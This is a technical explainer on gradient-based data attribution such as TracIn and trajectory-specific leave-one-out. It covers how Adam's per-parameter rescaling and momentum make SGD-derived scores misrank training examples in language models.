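# Data attribution for models trained with Adam, and when SGD-based scores are good enough

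## How a gradient dot product scores a training example

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods on language models, lists dataset curation, interpretability and data valuation among the uses of data attribution. A developer might want to know which documents taught a model a false claim, or which tenth of a dataset would be enough to teach it a skill.

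Measuring a training example's contribution exactly requires retraining the model, so methods for large models usually estimate it from gradients. The simplest methods take the dot product of two gradients. This formula comes from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest way to train a neural network. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes AdamW, a variant of the optimiser Adam, as the near-universal choice for modern models. Both Adam and AdamW rescale every gradient before using it, yet researchers still apply scores built for SGD to models trained with Adam. Knowing when this is safe requires knowing how the formula is derived.

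A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers written as a vector θ. The loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an example z. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(θ, z), has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At each training step, the optimiser takes a small group of examples, called the batch, computes their average gradient and moves the parameters so as to lower the loss. The learning rate η sets how far they move. Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals. The query q is the validation or test example whose loss the attribution is meant to explain.

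### From one training step to a score

Suppose that step t moves the parameters from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. If the move is short, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the query's new loss, treating the loss as a straight slope near θₜ:

ℓ(θₜ₊₁, q) ≈ ℓ(θₜ, q) + ∇ℓ(θₜ, q) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The approximation's error shrinks with the square of the move's length. Nothing so far depends on the optimiser.

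The optimiser comes in through the move itself. With SGD and a batch of one example zₜ, the parameters go straight against that example's gradient:

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, zₜ)

Putting this into the expansion gives the fall in the query's loss at step t:

ℓ(θₜ, q) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, q) ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, q) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, zₜ)

The right-hand side is the gradient dot product. It is positive when the gradients of the training example and the query point in broadly the same direction, so a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the query. Suppose a model has two parameters, the query's gradient is (3, −1), the training example's gradient is (2, 4) and the learning rate is 0.01. The dot product is 6 − 4 = 2, so a step on the training example should lower the query's loss by about 0.02.

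An example usually takes part in several steps, once in each pass over the data. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up the dot products over all of them and call the result TracIn:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, q) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), summed over the steps t that used z

Examples with a positive TracIn score are called proponents, and those with a negative score are called opponents. The formula uses a Taylor expansion to approximate an idealised score, which credits each example with the exact fall in the query's loss at that example's own steps. Summed over the whole training set, the idealised scores equal the total fall in the query's loss between the start and the end of training, because every step belongs to exactly one example and the intermediate losses cancel. TracIn scores sum to the same total, up to the error of the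 approximation.

### Why the credit divides among the examples in a batch

Real training uses batches of many examples, and there the idealised version breaks down. The query's loss changes once per step, by one number, and Pruthi and colleagues concede that there is no obvious way to divide that number among the members of the batch. The first-order approximation supplies a way. For a batch Bₜ of b examples, the SGD step is an average of per-example gradients:

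θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −(ηₜ/b) Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), summed over z in Bₜ

The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products. The predicted change in the query's loss therefore splits into b terms, each containing the gradient of only one training example, and that term is the example's score. Suppose the toy model has a second training example with gradient (−1, 2). Its dot product with the query's gradient is −3 − 2 = −5. In a batch of two, the first example scores 0.01 and the second −0.025, for a total of −0.015. Computing the step from the average gradient, (0.5, 3), gives the same total.

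This works when the query's loss is close to linear in the step and the step is linear in the per-example gradients. Any optimiser that takes short enough steps meets the first condition, but the second is a property of SGD.

Published checks of the approximation test only the first condition, that the loss is nearly linear over one step. Pruthi and colleagues used a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 240,000 parameters. They compared the predicted and actual loss change at each step for 100 random test images and found a correlation of 0.978. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) reports relative errors generally below 10% for the same kind of approximation on the language model GPT-2. Both checks are good evidence for the first condition, but they compare totals for a group of examples, so they don't show whether the division among examples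 is right under an optimiser other than SGD.

Computing TracIn in full means replaying every step of training, which is rarely practical. The version in common use, TracInCP, works from a handful of saved checkpoints θ₁, …, θₖ:

TracInCP(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(θᵢ, q), summed over the k checkpoints

The score's derivation assumes that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints and that the learning rate is constant there. To test whether the score could detect wrong labels, the original paper mislabelled 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, trained an image classifier on the result, and ranked the images by their scores on themselves. The first fifth of the ranking held more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for the two competing methods. This shows that the score is useful, though finding outliers is easier than ranking the causes of one particular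 prediction.

### What the authors of TracIn expected of other optimisers

Pruthi and colleagues knew that the second condition was specific to SGD. Directly after substituting the SGD step, they write that the formula "should be changed appropriately" for AdaGrad, Adam or Newton's method, and that the Taylor approximation stays valid as long as the steps are small. Later, however, they write that one should be able to redo the derivation for other optimisers and learning-rate schedules, and add, "we expect the practical form of TracInCP to remain the same". They give no argument for this. They also trained a model of Californian house prices with Adam and applied the checkpoint formula unchanged, despite the mismatch. They present the result as an illustration and say that it is not an evaluation.

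Pruthi and colleagues also interpret TracInCP as a counterfactual estimate of how the query's loss would change if training visited the example at each saved checkpoint. If that visit is an SGD step, the dot product is a defensible estimate for any network, whichever optimizer trained it. But a run that used Adam never took that step. Measuring how the example affected the trained model requires the step that Adam took. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, therefore treats the formula as specific to SGD and replaces the training gradient with Adam's update.

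### The effects that scores are checked against

Whether a score is right depends on what it is supposed to estimate. The oldest target is the leave-one-out effect, which is the difference in the query's loss between a model trained on the full dataset and one trained without the example. This target suits learning procedures that ignore the order of the data, but a language model often sees each document only once, and the same document can have a different effect early and late in training.

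Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, therefore tied the counterfactual to one particular run. Their rerun starts from the same initial parameters and takes the same batches in the same order, with one example missing from every step that used it. The divisor in the batch average stays as it was, so the other examples keep their weight. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, narrowed the removal to a single step and called the result trajectory-specific leave-one-out, or TSLOO:

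TSLOO(z, t) = ℓ(θ′, q) − ℓ(θ, q)

Here θ denotes the final parameters of the original run, and θ′ denotes those of a rerun that omits z from step t.

TracIn and TSLOO differ even for a model trained with SGD. TracIn measures how a training step changed the query's loss at that moment, while TSLOO measures how much of that effect remains when training ends. Wang, Song and their co-authors give the example of an early document about quantum computing, whose influence on the final model fades if the model later learns the same things from many similar documents. The two measures are close only for steps near the end of training. A poor match between TracIn scores and TSLOO therefore does not prove that the optimiser caused the difference, and a fair test of optimiser mismatch has to compare two scores that treat later steps the same way.

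The third target, the Shapley value, comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The players here are the N training examples, and a utility function U(S) gives the performance of a model trained on the subset S. An example's marginal contribution to S is U(S with z) − U(S). To get the Shapley value of z, one averages this contribution over all subsets of a given size that lack z, and then averages the results over all sizes from 0 to N − 1. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions together:

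- an example that never changes the utility gets zero;
- two examples with the same effect everywhere get the same value;
- values for a sum of utilities are the sums of the values;
- all the values add up to the total utility.

The conditions matter most when the data contain copies. Deleting one of two identical documents may change nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, whereas the Shapley value splits their joint contribution equally. However, calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a training run for every subset of the data. According to the documentation of the attribution library *Bergson* (2026), that is 2^N runs for N examples, or more than a billion for 30 examples.

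The Shapley value takes no extra computation when the utility is a sum with one term per example, because z then adds the same amount to every subset, and that amount is the average. The first-order loss change of a single SGD step is such a sum. Wang and colleagues use this fact to show that TracIn's dot product, with its sign reversed, is the Shapley value of an example within one step. These scores therefore divide credit for the step fairly in the game-theoretic sense.

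Signs vary from one definition to the next, and a slip turns a strong positive correlation into a strong negative one.

| Quantity | Change made to the training | Sign for an example that lowered the query's loss |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | None; the score reuses the recorded run | Positive |
| Leave-one-out, as loss with the example minus loss without it | The example leaves the dataset and training starts again | Negative |
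| TSLOO | The example leaves one step and the rest of the run repeats | Positive |
| Shapley value, with accuracy or negative loss as the utility | Training runs on every subset, with and without the example | Positive |

### Measuring the agreement

Fidelity is the correlation between the estimated scores and the effects measured by changing the training. For example, Deng and colleagues score many training examples, rerun the training without each one in turn, and correlate the scores with the measured effects.

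The right correlation depends on how the scores will be used. Pearson's r divides the covariance of the two lists by the product of their standard deviations, and reaches 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line. A few examples with huge effects can dominate it. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever the scores put the examples in the right order, whatever their sizes. Kendall's τ also depends only on order. It is the share of pairs that the two lists order the same way, minus the share that they order differently. For picking the best 5% of a dataset, only the order matters, so Spearman's ρ is the natural measure. Someone who wants to pay data owners in proportion to their contribution needs the sizes as well. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes none of the three correlations, so they would not be affected by an optimiser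 that only scaled all scores equally.

The effect of a single example is often too small to detect against the randomness of training. A common alternative, the linear datamodeling score, uses groups of examples. *Better Hessians Matter (2025)* describes drawing random subsets of the training data, retraining several times on each to average out the randomness, and computing the rank correlation between the measured changes and the summed scores of the examples in each subset. This also assumes that the effects of single examples add up to the effect of the group.

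### The updates of Adam and AdamW

These measured effects are defined for any optimiser, since one can always drop an example and train again. Adam changes the update step, and therefore the formula meant to predict the effect. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) defines the update using two running averages that carry over from step to step. Both averages start at zero, steps are counted from t = 0, and every operation in the step below applies to each parameter separately.

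1. gₜ = the average gradient of the batch Bₜ at θₜ. This is the same quantity that SGD uses.
2. mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ. The first moment m is a running average of gradients, and β₁ sets how slowly it forgets.
3. vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ². The second moment v is a running average of squared gradients, with its own rate β₂.
4. m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ⁺¹) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ⁺¹). Because both averages start at zero, they are too small at first, and these divisions correct for it. The correction fades as t grows.
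5. θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε). The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Kingma and Ba recommend β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001, and the *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey (2025)* still gives the same β₁, β₂ and ε as a reliable starting point for most vision and language models. With these values, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in m and its square has a weight of 0.001 in v, so m averages gradients over roughly the last ten steps and v averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand. Adam's preconditioner is the factor 1/(√v̂ₜ + ε), which rescales each parameter's entry and is small for parameters with a history of large gradients. If all gradients were ten times as large, m̂ and √v̂ would both grow tenfold and, apart from the effect of ε, the step would stay the same.

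AdamW changes only the last line. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, looked at weight decay, the habit of shrinking all parameters slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. With SGD one can get the same result by adding a penalty on large parameters to the loss. With Adam one cannot, because the penalty's gradient passes through the preconditioner, and parameters with large past gradients then shrink too little. AdamW applies the decay directly to the parameters. In the form that Deng and colleagues use:

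θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* gives 0.1 as the typical value for training large language models.

The Taylor expansion still holds for Adam, but the change in loss no longer divides cleanly among the examples in the batch. Most of m, the running average of gradients, comes from earlier batches, so examples outside the current batch also affect the update. The decay term can't be attributed to any example in the batch. The current gradient also enters the denominator through its square, which includes products of different examples' gradients.

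The last effect is clearest at the first step, t = 0. There the corrections make m̂ equal to g and √v̂ equal to the absolute value of g, so Adam moves each parameter by almost exactly η in one direction or the other, however large the gradient is. Take one parameter and a batch of two examples with gradients 3 and −1, which average to 1. SGD moves the parameter by −η, with −1.5η from the first example and +0.5η from the second. Adam also moves it by −η, but the first example alone would move it by −η and the second alone by +η, which sum to zero. Removing the second example from the batch doesn't change Adam's step, although SGD's formula gives that example a third as much weight as the first, with the opposite sign.

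*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same difficulty. The existing derivation assumes that updates are linear combinations of gradients, and Adam's are not. It is unclear how much of the dot product score still applies when the step is no longer a sum of per-example gradients. Later steps depart less from linearity than the first, because by then a single batch barely changes v.

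## What rescaling each parameter does to the dot product

After the early steps, a single batch usually changes Adam's denominators √v̂ + ε only slightly, so it is reasonable to start by holding them fixed at their current values. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) uses the same simplification to study the direction of a single Adam step. Holding the denominators fixed isolates the per-parameter scaling, which is one of two features that Deng and colleagues say make AdamW hard to attribute. The other is its use of running averages, which carry effects from step to step.

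Each parameter i now has a constant factor dᵢ = 1/(√v̂ᵢ + ε). Let D be the diagonal matrix of these factors, so that Dg is the gradient g with every entry multiplied by its own factor. Let u be the query's gradient and g the gradient of one training example. That example's part of the Adam step is −ηDg, times a constant that is the same for every parameter and every example in the batch. The Taylor expansion then gives a score that differs from the SGD-based score only by D:

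SGD-based score: u · g = Σ uᵢgᵢ

Rescaled score: u · Dg = Σ dᵢuᵢgᵢ

Both formulas leave out the learning rate, which does not affect the ranking within a step. The step is linear in the gradients again, so the credit splits into a separate term for each example in the batch. Earlier batches also add terms through the first moment, but those do not change the scores of examples in the current batch. The factors apply only once, to the training gradient. The query's gradient stays raw, as in the method of Xia and colleagues, because Adam takes no step on the query.

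### An example in which the order reverses

Suppose a model has two parameters, the query's gradient is (1, 1), and the root second moments √v̂ are (10, 0.1). If ε is negligible, the rescaling factors are 0.1 and 10.

| Training example | Gradient | SGD-based score | Rescaled gradient | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, −1) | 10 − 1 = 9 | (1, −10) | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | (0.1, 5) | 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 |

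A is six times as helpful as B under the SGD-based score. With Adam's factors, B is still helpful, but A is harmful because a step on A raises the query's loss.

The root second moment is roughly the typical size of a parameter's recent gradients, so dividing by it expresses each gradient entry as a multiple of that size. A's entry of 10 is ordinary for the first parameter, but its −1 is ten times the usual size for the second. If A were the whole batch, its gradient would also raise the second parameter's denominator by about 5% at β₂ = 0.999, which is too little to change the order.

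A's score could change sign because its two products with the query's gradient, 10 and −1, pull in opposite directions. B's products are both positive, and no set of positive factors can make their sum negative. More generally, let κ be the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest. The sign is certain to survive the rescaling if

|Σ uᵢgᵢ| > (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) · Σ |uᵢgᵢ|

Here κ is 100, so the fraction is 0.98. For A, the left side is 9 and the right side is 0.98 × 11, or about 10.8, so the guarantee fails. It will also fail for most examples in a large network, because millions of positive and negative products largely cancel. It always holds for an example's score on itself, because every product is a square. The self-scores that Pruthi and colleagues used to find wrong labels therefore stay positive under Adam's factors, although their order can change.

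### When the two scores agree

If all the denominators are equal, the rescaling multiplies every score by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The scores can also agree when the factors differ, because a parameter contributes to the dot product only if both gradients are nonzero there. If the query's gradient lies entirely on parameters with similar factors, the rescaling multiplies every training example's score by nearly the same number. It is not enough for each training example's gradient to lie on parameters with similar factors, because those factors can vary from one example to another. If one example's gradient lies on parameters with a factor of 0.1 and another's on parameters with a factor of 10, neither gradient changes direction, but the second example's score grows a hundredfold relative to the first's.

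The constant ε can also even out the factors. When ε is much larger than every √v̂, each factor is close to 1/ε, and Adam becomes SGD (with momentum) at a learning rate of η/ε. The two-parameter example shows the transition:

| ε | Rescaled score of A | Rescaled score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.081 | 0.014 |

A's score becomes higher than B's once ε exceeds about 1.9, well below the larger root second moment of 10. At ε = 100, A's score is 5.7 times B's, close to the SGD ratio of 6.

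Language models normally train far from this limit. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective learning rate, η/(√v̂ + ε), in a language model with 130 million parameters. Adam's learning rate peaked at 0.003, and each layer's average effective rate was between about 100 and 10,000 for most of training. At the peak learning rate, this corresponds to denominators of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The usual ε of 10⁻⁸ is at least 30 times smaller, so it matters only for parameters with exceptionally small gradients, where it caps the factor at 1/ε.

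The position of ε in the formula also affects the score. Xia and colleagues put ε under the root, writing the denominator as √(v̂ + ε). With an ε of 10⁻⁸, the denominator can't fall below 10⁻⁴, which is larger than the typical denominators in the model that Glentis and colleagues studied. For that model, a score computed this way would be close to the SGD-based score, even though its formula includes Adam's second moment. Gradients are larger in some other settings, such as training with small batches, so anyone computing an optimiser-aware score should compare ε with the recorded values of v̂ and use the same form of the denominator as the training code.

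### How far the factors can turn a gradient

The angle between g and Dg measures how far the factors turn an example's contribution away from the SGD direction. Writing ‖g‖ for the length of g, its cosine is

cos(g, Dg) = (g · Dg) / (‖g‖ ‖Dg‖)

The cosine is always positive, because all the factors are. How small it can get follows from the Kantorovich inequality. In the form given in *Ky Fan inequalities* (2011), the inequality covers any vector x of length 1 and any positive-definite matrix H with largest eigenvalue λ₁ and smallest eigenvalue λₙ:

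(x · Hx)(x · H⁻¹x) ≤ (λ₁ + λₙ)² / (4λ₁λₙ)

D qualifies, since a diagonal matrix with positive entries is positive-definite and its eigenvalues are those entries. Now take H = D, and let x be the vector with entries √dᵢ gᵢ, divided by its length. The first bracket becomes ‖Dg‖²/(g · Dg) and the second ‖g‖²/(g · Dg). Their product is 1/cos²(g, Dg). Since κ = λ₁/λₙ, rearranging gives

cos(g, Dg) ≥ 2√κ / (1 + κ)

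Some gradients reach this bound. Gustafson (2015), in *Antieigenvalue Analysis, New Applications*, gives the same expression for the smallest cosine between a vector and its image under a symmetric positive-definite matrix, and notes that two "maximally turned" directions reach it. With two parameters, these are the gradients whose entry on the small-factor parameter is √κ times as large in magnitude as the other entry. The gradient in Example A is one of them, since κ is 100 and its entries are 10 and −1. Its cosine is 20/101, or about 0.20.

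For κ = 4 the bound is 0.8, an angle of 37°. For κ = 100 it is 0.20, or 79°, and for κ = 10,000 it is 0.02, or 89°. If the query's gradient pointed in a random direction, the chance that the two scores had opposite signs would be the angle divided by 180°. At these worst-case angles, that chance is 20%, 44% and 49%, so with κ = 10,000 the sign of the SGD-based score could be almost uninformative.

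The typical case can be much better than the worst case. One unusual parameter among a billion can make κ enormous while having no noticeable effect on any score. A gradient reaches the bound only if it lies entirely on the parameters with the largest and smallest factors, in exactly the right proportion. If it lies mostly on parameters with similar factors, rescaling barely changes its direction, however large κ is.

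A simple model shows how much the typical case can differ. Fix the query, let sᵢ = √v̂ᵢ, and ignore ε. Suppose that the entries of the training gradients vary around zero, uncorrelated with one another, and that entry i has typical size sᵢ. The SGD-based scores then have variance Σ uᵢ²sᵢ², the rescaled scores have variance Σ uᵢ², and their covariance is Σ uᵢ²sᵢ. Pearson's correlation between the two sets of scores is therefore

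r = Σ uᵢ²sᵢ / √(Σ uᵢ²sᵢ² · Σ uᵢ²)

This is the cosine between u and the vector with entries sᵢuᵢ, so it obeys the same lower bound. The table compares the bound with two less extreme cases, in which the scales sᵢ are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis between their smallest and largest values. The query's gradient is equally large on all parameters in one case, and large wherever the training gradients are large in the other.

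| κ | Worst case | Query gradient equally large everywhere | Query gradient proportional to sᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.94 |

In the last column, both scores depend mostly on the same large-gradient parameters, so they largely agree even when the factors differ by 10,000 to 1. Real gradient entries are correlated, so these numbers can't be used to predict results for any particular model, but they do show that κ alone does little to determine how well the scores agree. The SGD-based score does worst when part of the query's gradient lies on parameters whose training gradients are usually small, because the factors give those parameters more weight.

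### Why gradient scales differ so much in transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a stack of layers processes the vectors, and an output layer predicts the next token. Much of the evidence on the size of gradients in these parts comes from research into why Adam trains language models so much better than SGD.

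Gradients differ between layers partly because training computes them backwards, from the output towards the input, and every layer on the way multiplies them. Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, trace part of the difference to layer normalisation, which scales the vectors inside the network to a standard size. It multiplies the gradient by a factor that depends on the input. In older "Post-LN" transformers, normalisation sits on the main path through the network, so these factors compound from layer to layer, whereas in "Pre-LN" transformers the gradient can bypass it.

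Tomihari and Sato measured how unequal gradient norms were across parameter blocks using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks have equal norms and approaches 1 when one block has nearly all of the total norm. For the language model RoBERTa at random initialisation, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the coefficient was 0.88 with Pre-LN and 0.94 with Post-LN. RoBERTa's gradients were smaller near the input than near the output. The gradients of ResNet18, a convolutional network for images, were much more even.

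Token frequency creates differences inside a single layer. The output layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Let x be the vector that reaches the output layer at some position in the text, and pₖ the probability that the model gives to token k. At that position the gradient for row k is

(pₖ − 1)x if the next token is k, and pₖx if it is not.

For a rare token, pₖ is usually close to zero, so its row gets a sizeable gradient only when the token appears. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a linear model, a row's gradient averaged over the whole dataset becomes roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Token frequencies in natural language approximately follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k, so the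 most common token is about 10,000 times as frequent as the 10,000th.

However, Adam's second moment averages the squares of batch gradients, so √v̂ shrinks more slowly than the average gradient as tokens become rarer. Glentis and colleagues prove, under assumptions suited to early training, that the expected squared gradient of a token's row grows at least roughly in proportion to the token's frequency. A 10,000-fold difference in frequency then means at least about a 100-fold difference in √v̂. Their measurements agree in direction, with much larger output-layer gradients for common tokens than for rare ones, and far more even updates under Adam. In both their theory and their measurements, larger batches widen the disparity in gradients.

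### What the gap between Adam and SGD adds

Experiments on training speed suggest that Adam's larger factors make rare tokens count for more. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and split the data into ten groups of about equal size, ordered by how common the next token was. SGD made little or no progress on the groups with the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on all ten. To test whether frequency was the cause, they took a dataset of handwritten digits, with ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. They made the new images by stamping barcodes on copies of existing ones. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which held half the data, while Adam learned both halves.

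The effect appears even in a very simple model. In *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, Yadav, Xie and Li (2025) simplified a one-layer transformer until it learned only how often each token occurs. Gradient descent was still slow on rare tokens, even when every step used the whole dataset. They prove that sign descent, which moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, avoids this slowdown. Sign descent is a common stand-in for Adam, but explaining Adam's own advantage in this model remains an open problem.

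Token frequency cannot be the whole explanation for Adam's advantage. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on human DNA, with a vocabulary of five tokens and nearly uniform frequencies, and SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. In a 50-million-parameter language model otherwise trained with SGD, using Adam for the output layer alone closed 69% of the gap in training loss, and using it for the embeddings alone closed 33%. Using Adam for the output layer, the embeddings and the normalisation layers together left about 12% of the gap. In most of their settings, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones.

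These experiments compare final losses, which are only indirect evidence about attribution, because two optimisers can reach the same loss while giving individual examples quite different weights. Glentis and colleagues stabilised SGD by clipping unusually large gradients and raised its learning rate to 300. For a model with a billion parameters, this reduced SGD's excess validation loss relative to Adam from 57% to 3.5%. The result suggests that much of Adam's benefit comes from larger steps overall, which alone would not change the ranking of examples. But it does not show that the rankings were similar in the two runs. Direct measurements of gradient size are better evidence for attribution, and they do not depend on which explanation of the gap between SGD and Adam is right.

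The same distinction matters for fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the average distance between the curvature profiles of different blocks of parameters, where curvature is how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters move. The distance was about 0.1 for convolutional networks and 83 for GPT-2 at the start of training, but 19 for a pre-trained GPT-2 on a fine-tuning task. On that task, SGD was still slower than Adam but reached a similar loss.

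Adam's factors depend on the size of past gradients and not directly on curvature, so the curvature results are not enough to conclude that SGD-based scores are safer for fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato found that blocks with high curvature tend to have large gradients, but in their Post-LN model the Gini coefficient of the gradients was 0.94 both at random initialisation and after pre-training. The curvature and gradient results come from different models and measures, so they do not contradict each other. But the gradient measure is closer to Adam's factors, and it gives no sign that pre-training evens out the scales.

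### Which examples SGD-based scores underrate

SGD-based scores underrate training examples that affect the query mainly through parameters with small root second moments. In a language model, the clearest candidates are documents that share rare tokens with the query, such as an uncommon name, a technical term or words from a language that is rare in the training data.

Suppose two documents each affect the query through a single token they share with it, and one document's token is 10,000 times as common as the other's. If their gradients have equal dot products with the query's gradient, their SGD-based scores tie. But if √v̂ grows with the square root of frequency, the document with the rare token has a rescaled score 100 times as high. When the query has almost no gradient on the rare token's row, the large rescaling factor there makes little difference.

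The same reasoning may apply to the embedding table, since Kunstner and colleagues expect rare input tokens to cause a similar imbalance there. The reasoning also applies to effects through layers with small gradients, which in RoBERTa were those near the input. SGD-based scores underrate harmful effects through such parameters as much as helpful ones. In the two-parameter example, A looked helpful only because the SGD-based score gave too little weight to the harm it did through the second parameter.

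Conversely, SGD-based scores are too high for examples that resemble the query mainly in common tokens or in layers with large gradients. Ding and colleagues measured a weak correlation between data values under the two optimisers, and suggest that one reason may be that Adam strongly reduces the weight of examples that are influential under SGD. They did not test the rescaling separately from Adam's other effects.

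The hundredfold figure is least reliable for the rarest tokens. If a token returns only after several thousand steps, the contribution of its last appearance to the second moment has mostly decayed, so the token's new gradient can make up most of the denominator.

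## How an example changes Adam's running averages

Treating Adam's denominators as fixed is only an approximation, because an example's gradient enters both running averages. Let a be the example's gradient divided by the batch size, which is its share of the batch gradient gₜ. The first moment mₜ contains (1 − β₁)a, and the second moment vₜ contains a multiple of gₜ², where gₜ includes a. Removing the example changes the current step and every later step until its contribution to both averages has decayed to a negligible size.

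### Momentum delays the credit

Adam applies only a fraction 1 − β₁ of a new gradient at once. After k more steps, the first moment still holds (1 − β₁)β₁ᵏ a. Leaving the bias correction aside, the gradient therefore reaches the parameters in instalments with weights

(1 − β₁), (1 − β₁)β₁, (1 − β₁)β₁², …

The weights add up to 1, and the first n of them add up to 1 − β₁ⁿ. At β₁ = 0.9, Adam applies 10% of an example's gradient in the step where the example appears, 65% within the first ten steps and 90% within the first 22.

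With D as the diagonal matrix of Adam's rescaling factors and u as the query's gradient, the delayed score is

Σ ηₜ₊ₖ (1 − β₁)β₁ᵏ uₜ₊ₖ · Dₜ₊ₖ a, summed over k ≥ 0

If the learning rate, the factors and the query's gradient stay constant for a few dozen steps, this sum equals η u · Da, the rescaled score without momentum. If the query's gradient changes slowly, the sum uses its recent average instead of its value at step t. All examples in a batch have the same weights, so their ranking changes only if the query's gradient changes direction or the factors change relative to one another during those steps.

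*Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) measured this kind of delayed effect. Liu and Li started two copies of a model from the same state, gave them different batch gradients at one step and the same batches afterwards, and tracked the difference in a test loss. In artificial problems with 512 parameters, the direction of the test loss gradient changed little over 32 steps, and its smallest cosine with the starting direction was 0.914 in the median case.

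The turning of the test gradient mattered more in small image classifiers. Liu and Li ranked batches by their largest effect over 12 steps, using a linear approximation of the full AdamW dynamics. The correlation with the measured ranking was 0.89 for a convolutional network and 0.76 for a fully connected one. Freezing the test gradient at its first value cut these correlations to 0.71 and 0.51. The classifiers had trained for only 100 steps, so the drop may be smaller later in training, but it shows that freezing the test gradient works well only if the gradient turns slowly.

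Liu and Li also split the change that a batch leaves behind. They reran the 12 steps with only the parameters, only m, or only v changed, and added up the absolute differences in loss. Most of a batch's effect arrives after its own step, and the instalment weights predict the split fairly well. The immediate parameter change has a weight of 0.1 in all 12 measurements, for a total of 1.2. The later instalments build up from 0 to about 0.62, for a total of 4.3, so the predicted shares are 22% and 78%. The measured responses, which need not add up to 100%, were 22% and 82% of the full response in the convolutional network, and 25% and 83% in the other network.

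The delay changes comparisons between steps near the end of training, because the run stops before their gradients have been fully applied. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that the total weight of a gradient falls from 0.815 to 0.100 across the last 16 steps before the measurement. Two identical examples can therefore differ eightfold in their effect on the final model, depending on which of those steps they appear in.

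The order of the data also matters more under Adam than under SGD, for the same reason. Under SGD, reordering the same batches within a short window has no effect to first order in the learning rate. Sweeney found that the variance between orderings grew as the learning rate to the power 4.00 under SGD, 2.00 under SGD with momentum and 1.83 under AdamW. Halving the learning rate would cut that variance by a factor of 16 under SGD but only by about 4 under the other two. Momentum is enough to produce this difference, without any rescaling of parameters.

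Adam spreads each gradient's contribution over later steps, so examples seen near the end of training lose part of their weight. In a run of 100,000 steps, this affects almost no examples, but experiments that test attribution methods are often far shorter. Deng and colleagues' handwritten-digit runs use 4,992 images in batches of 64, so each run lasts 78 steps. Examples in the last 21 steps lose more than a tenth of their weight. At the start of a run, bias correction increases the weight of examples instead. If Adam's denominators were fixed, the first gradient's weights would add up to about 3.

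### The denominator breaks additivity

Momentum alone keeps credit additive, because the first moment is a weighted sum of gradients and each example's contribution can be tracked separately. Adam's denominator makes credit non-additive, because all the examples share it and it depends on the square of their summed gradients.

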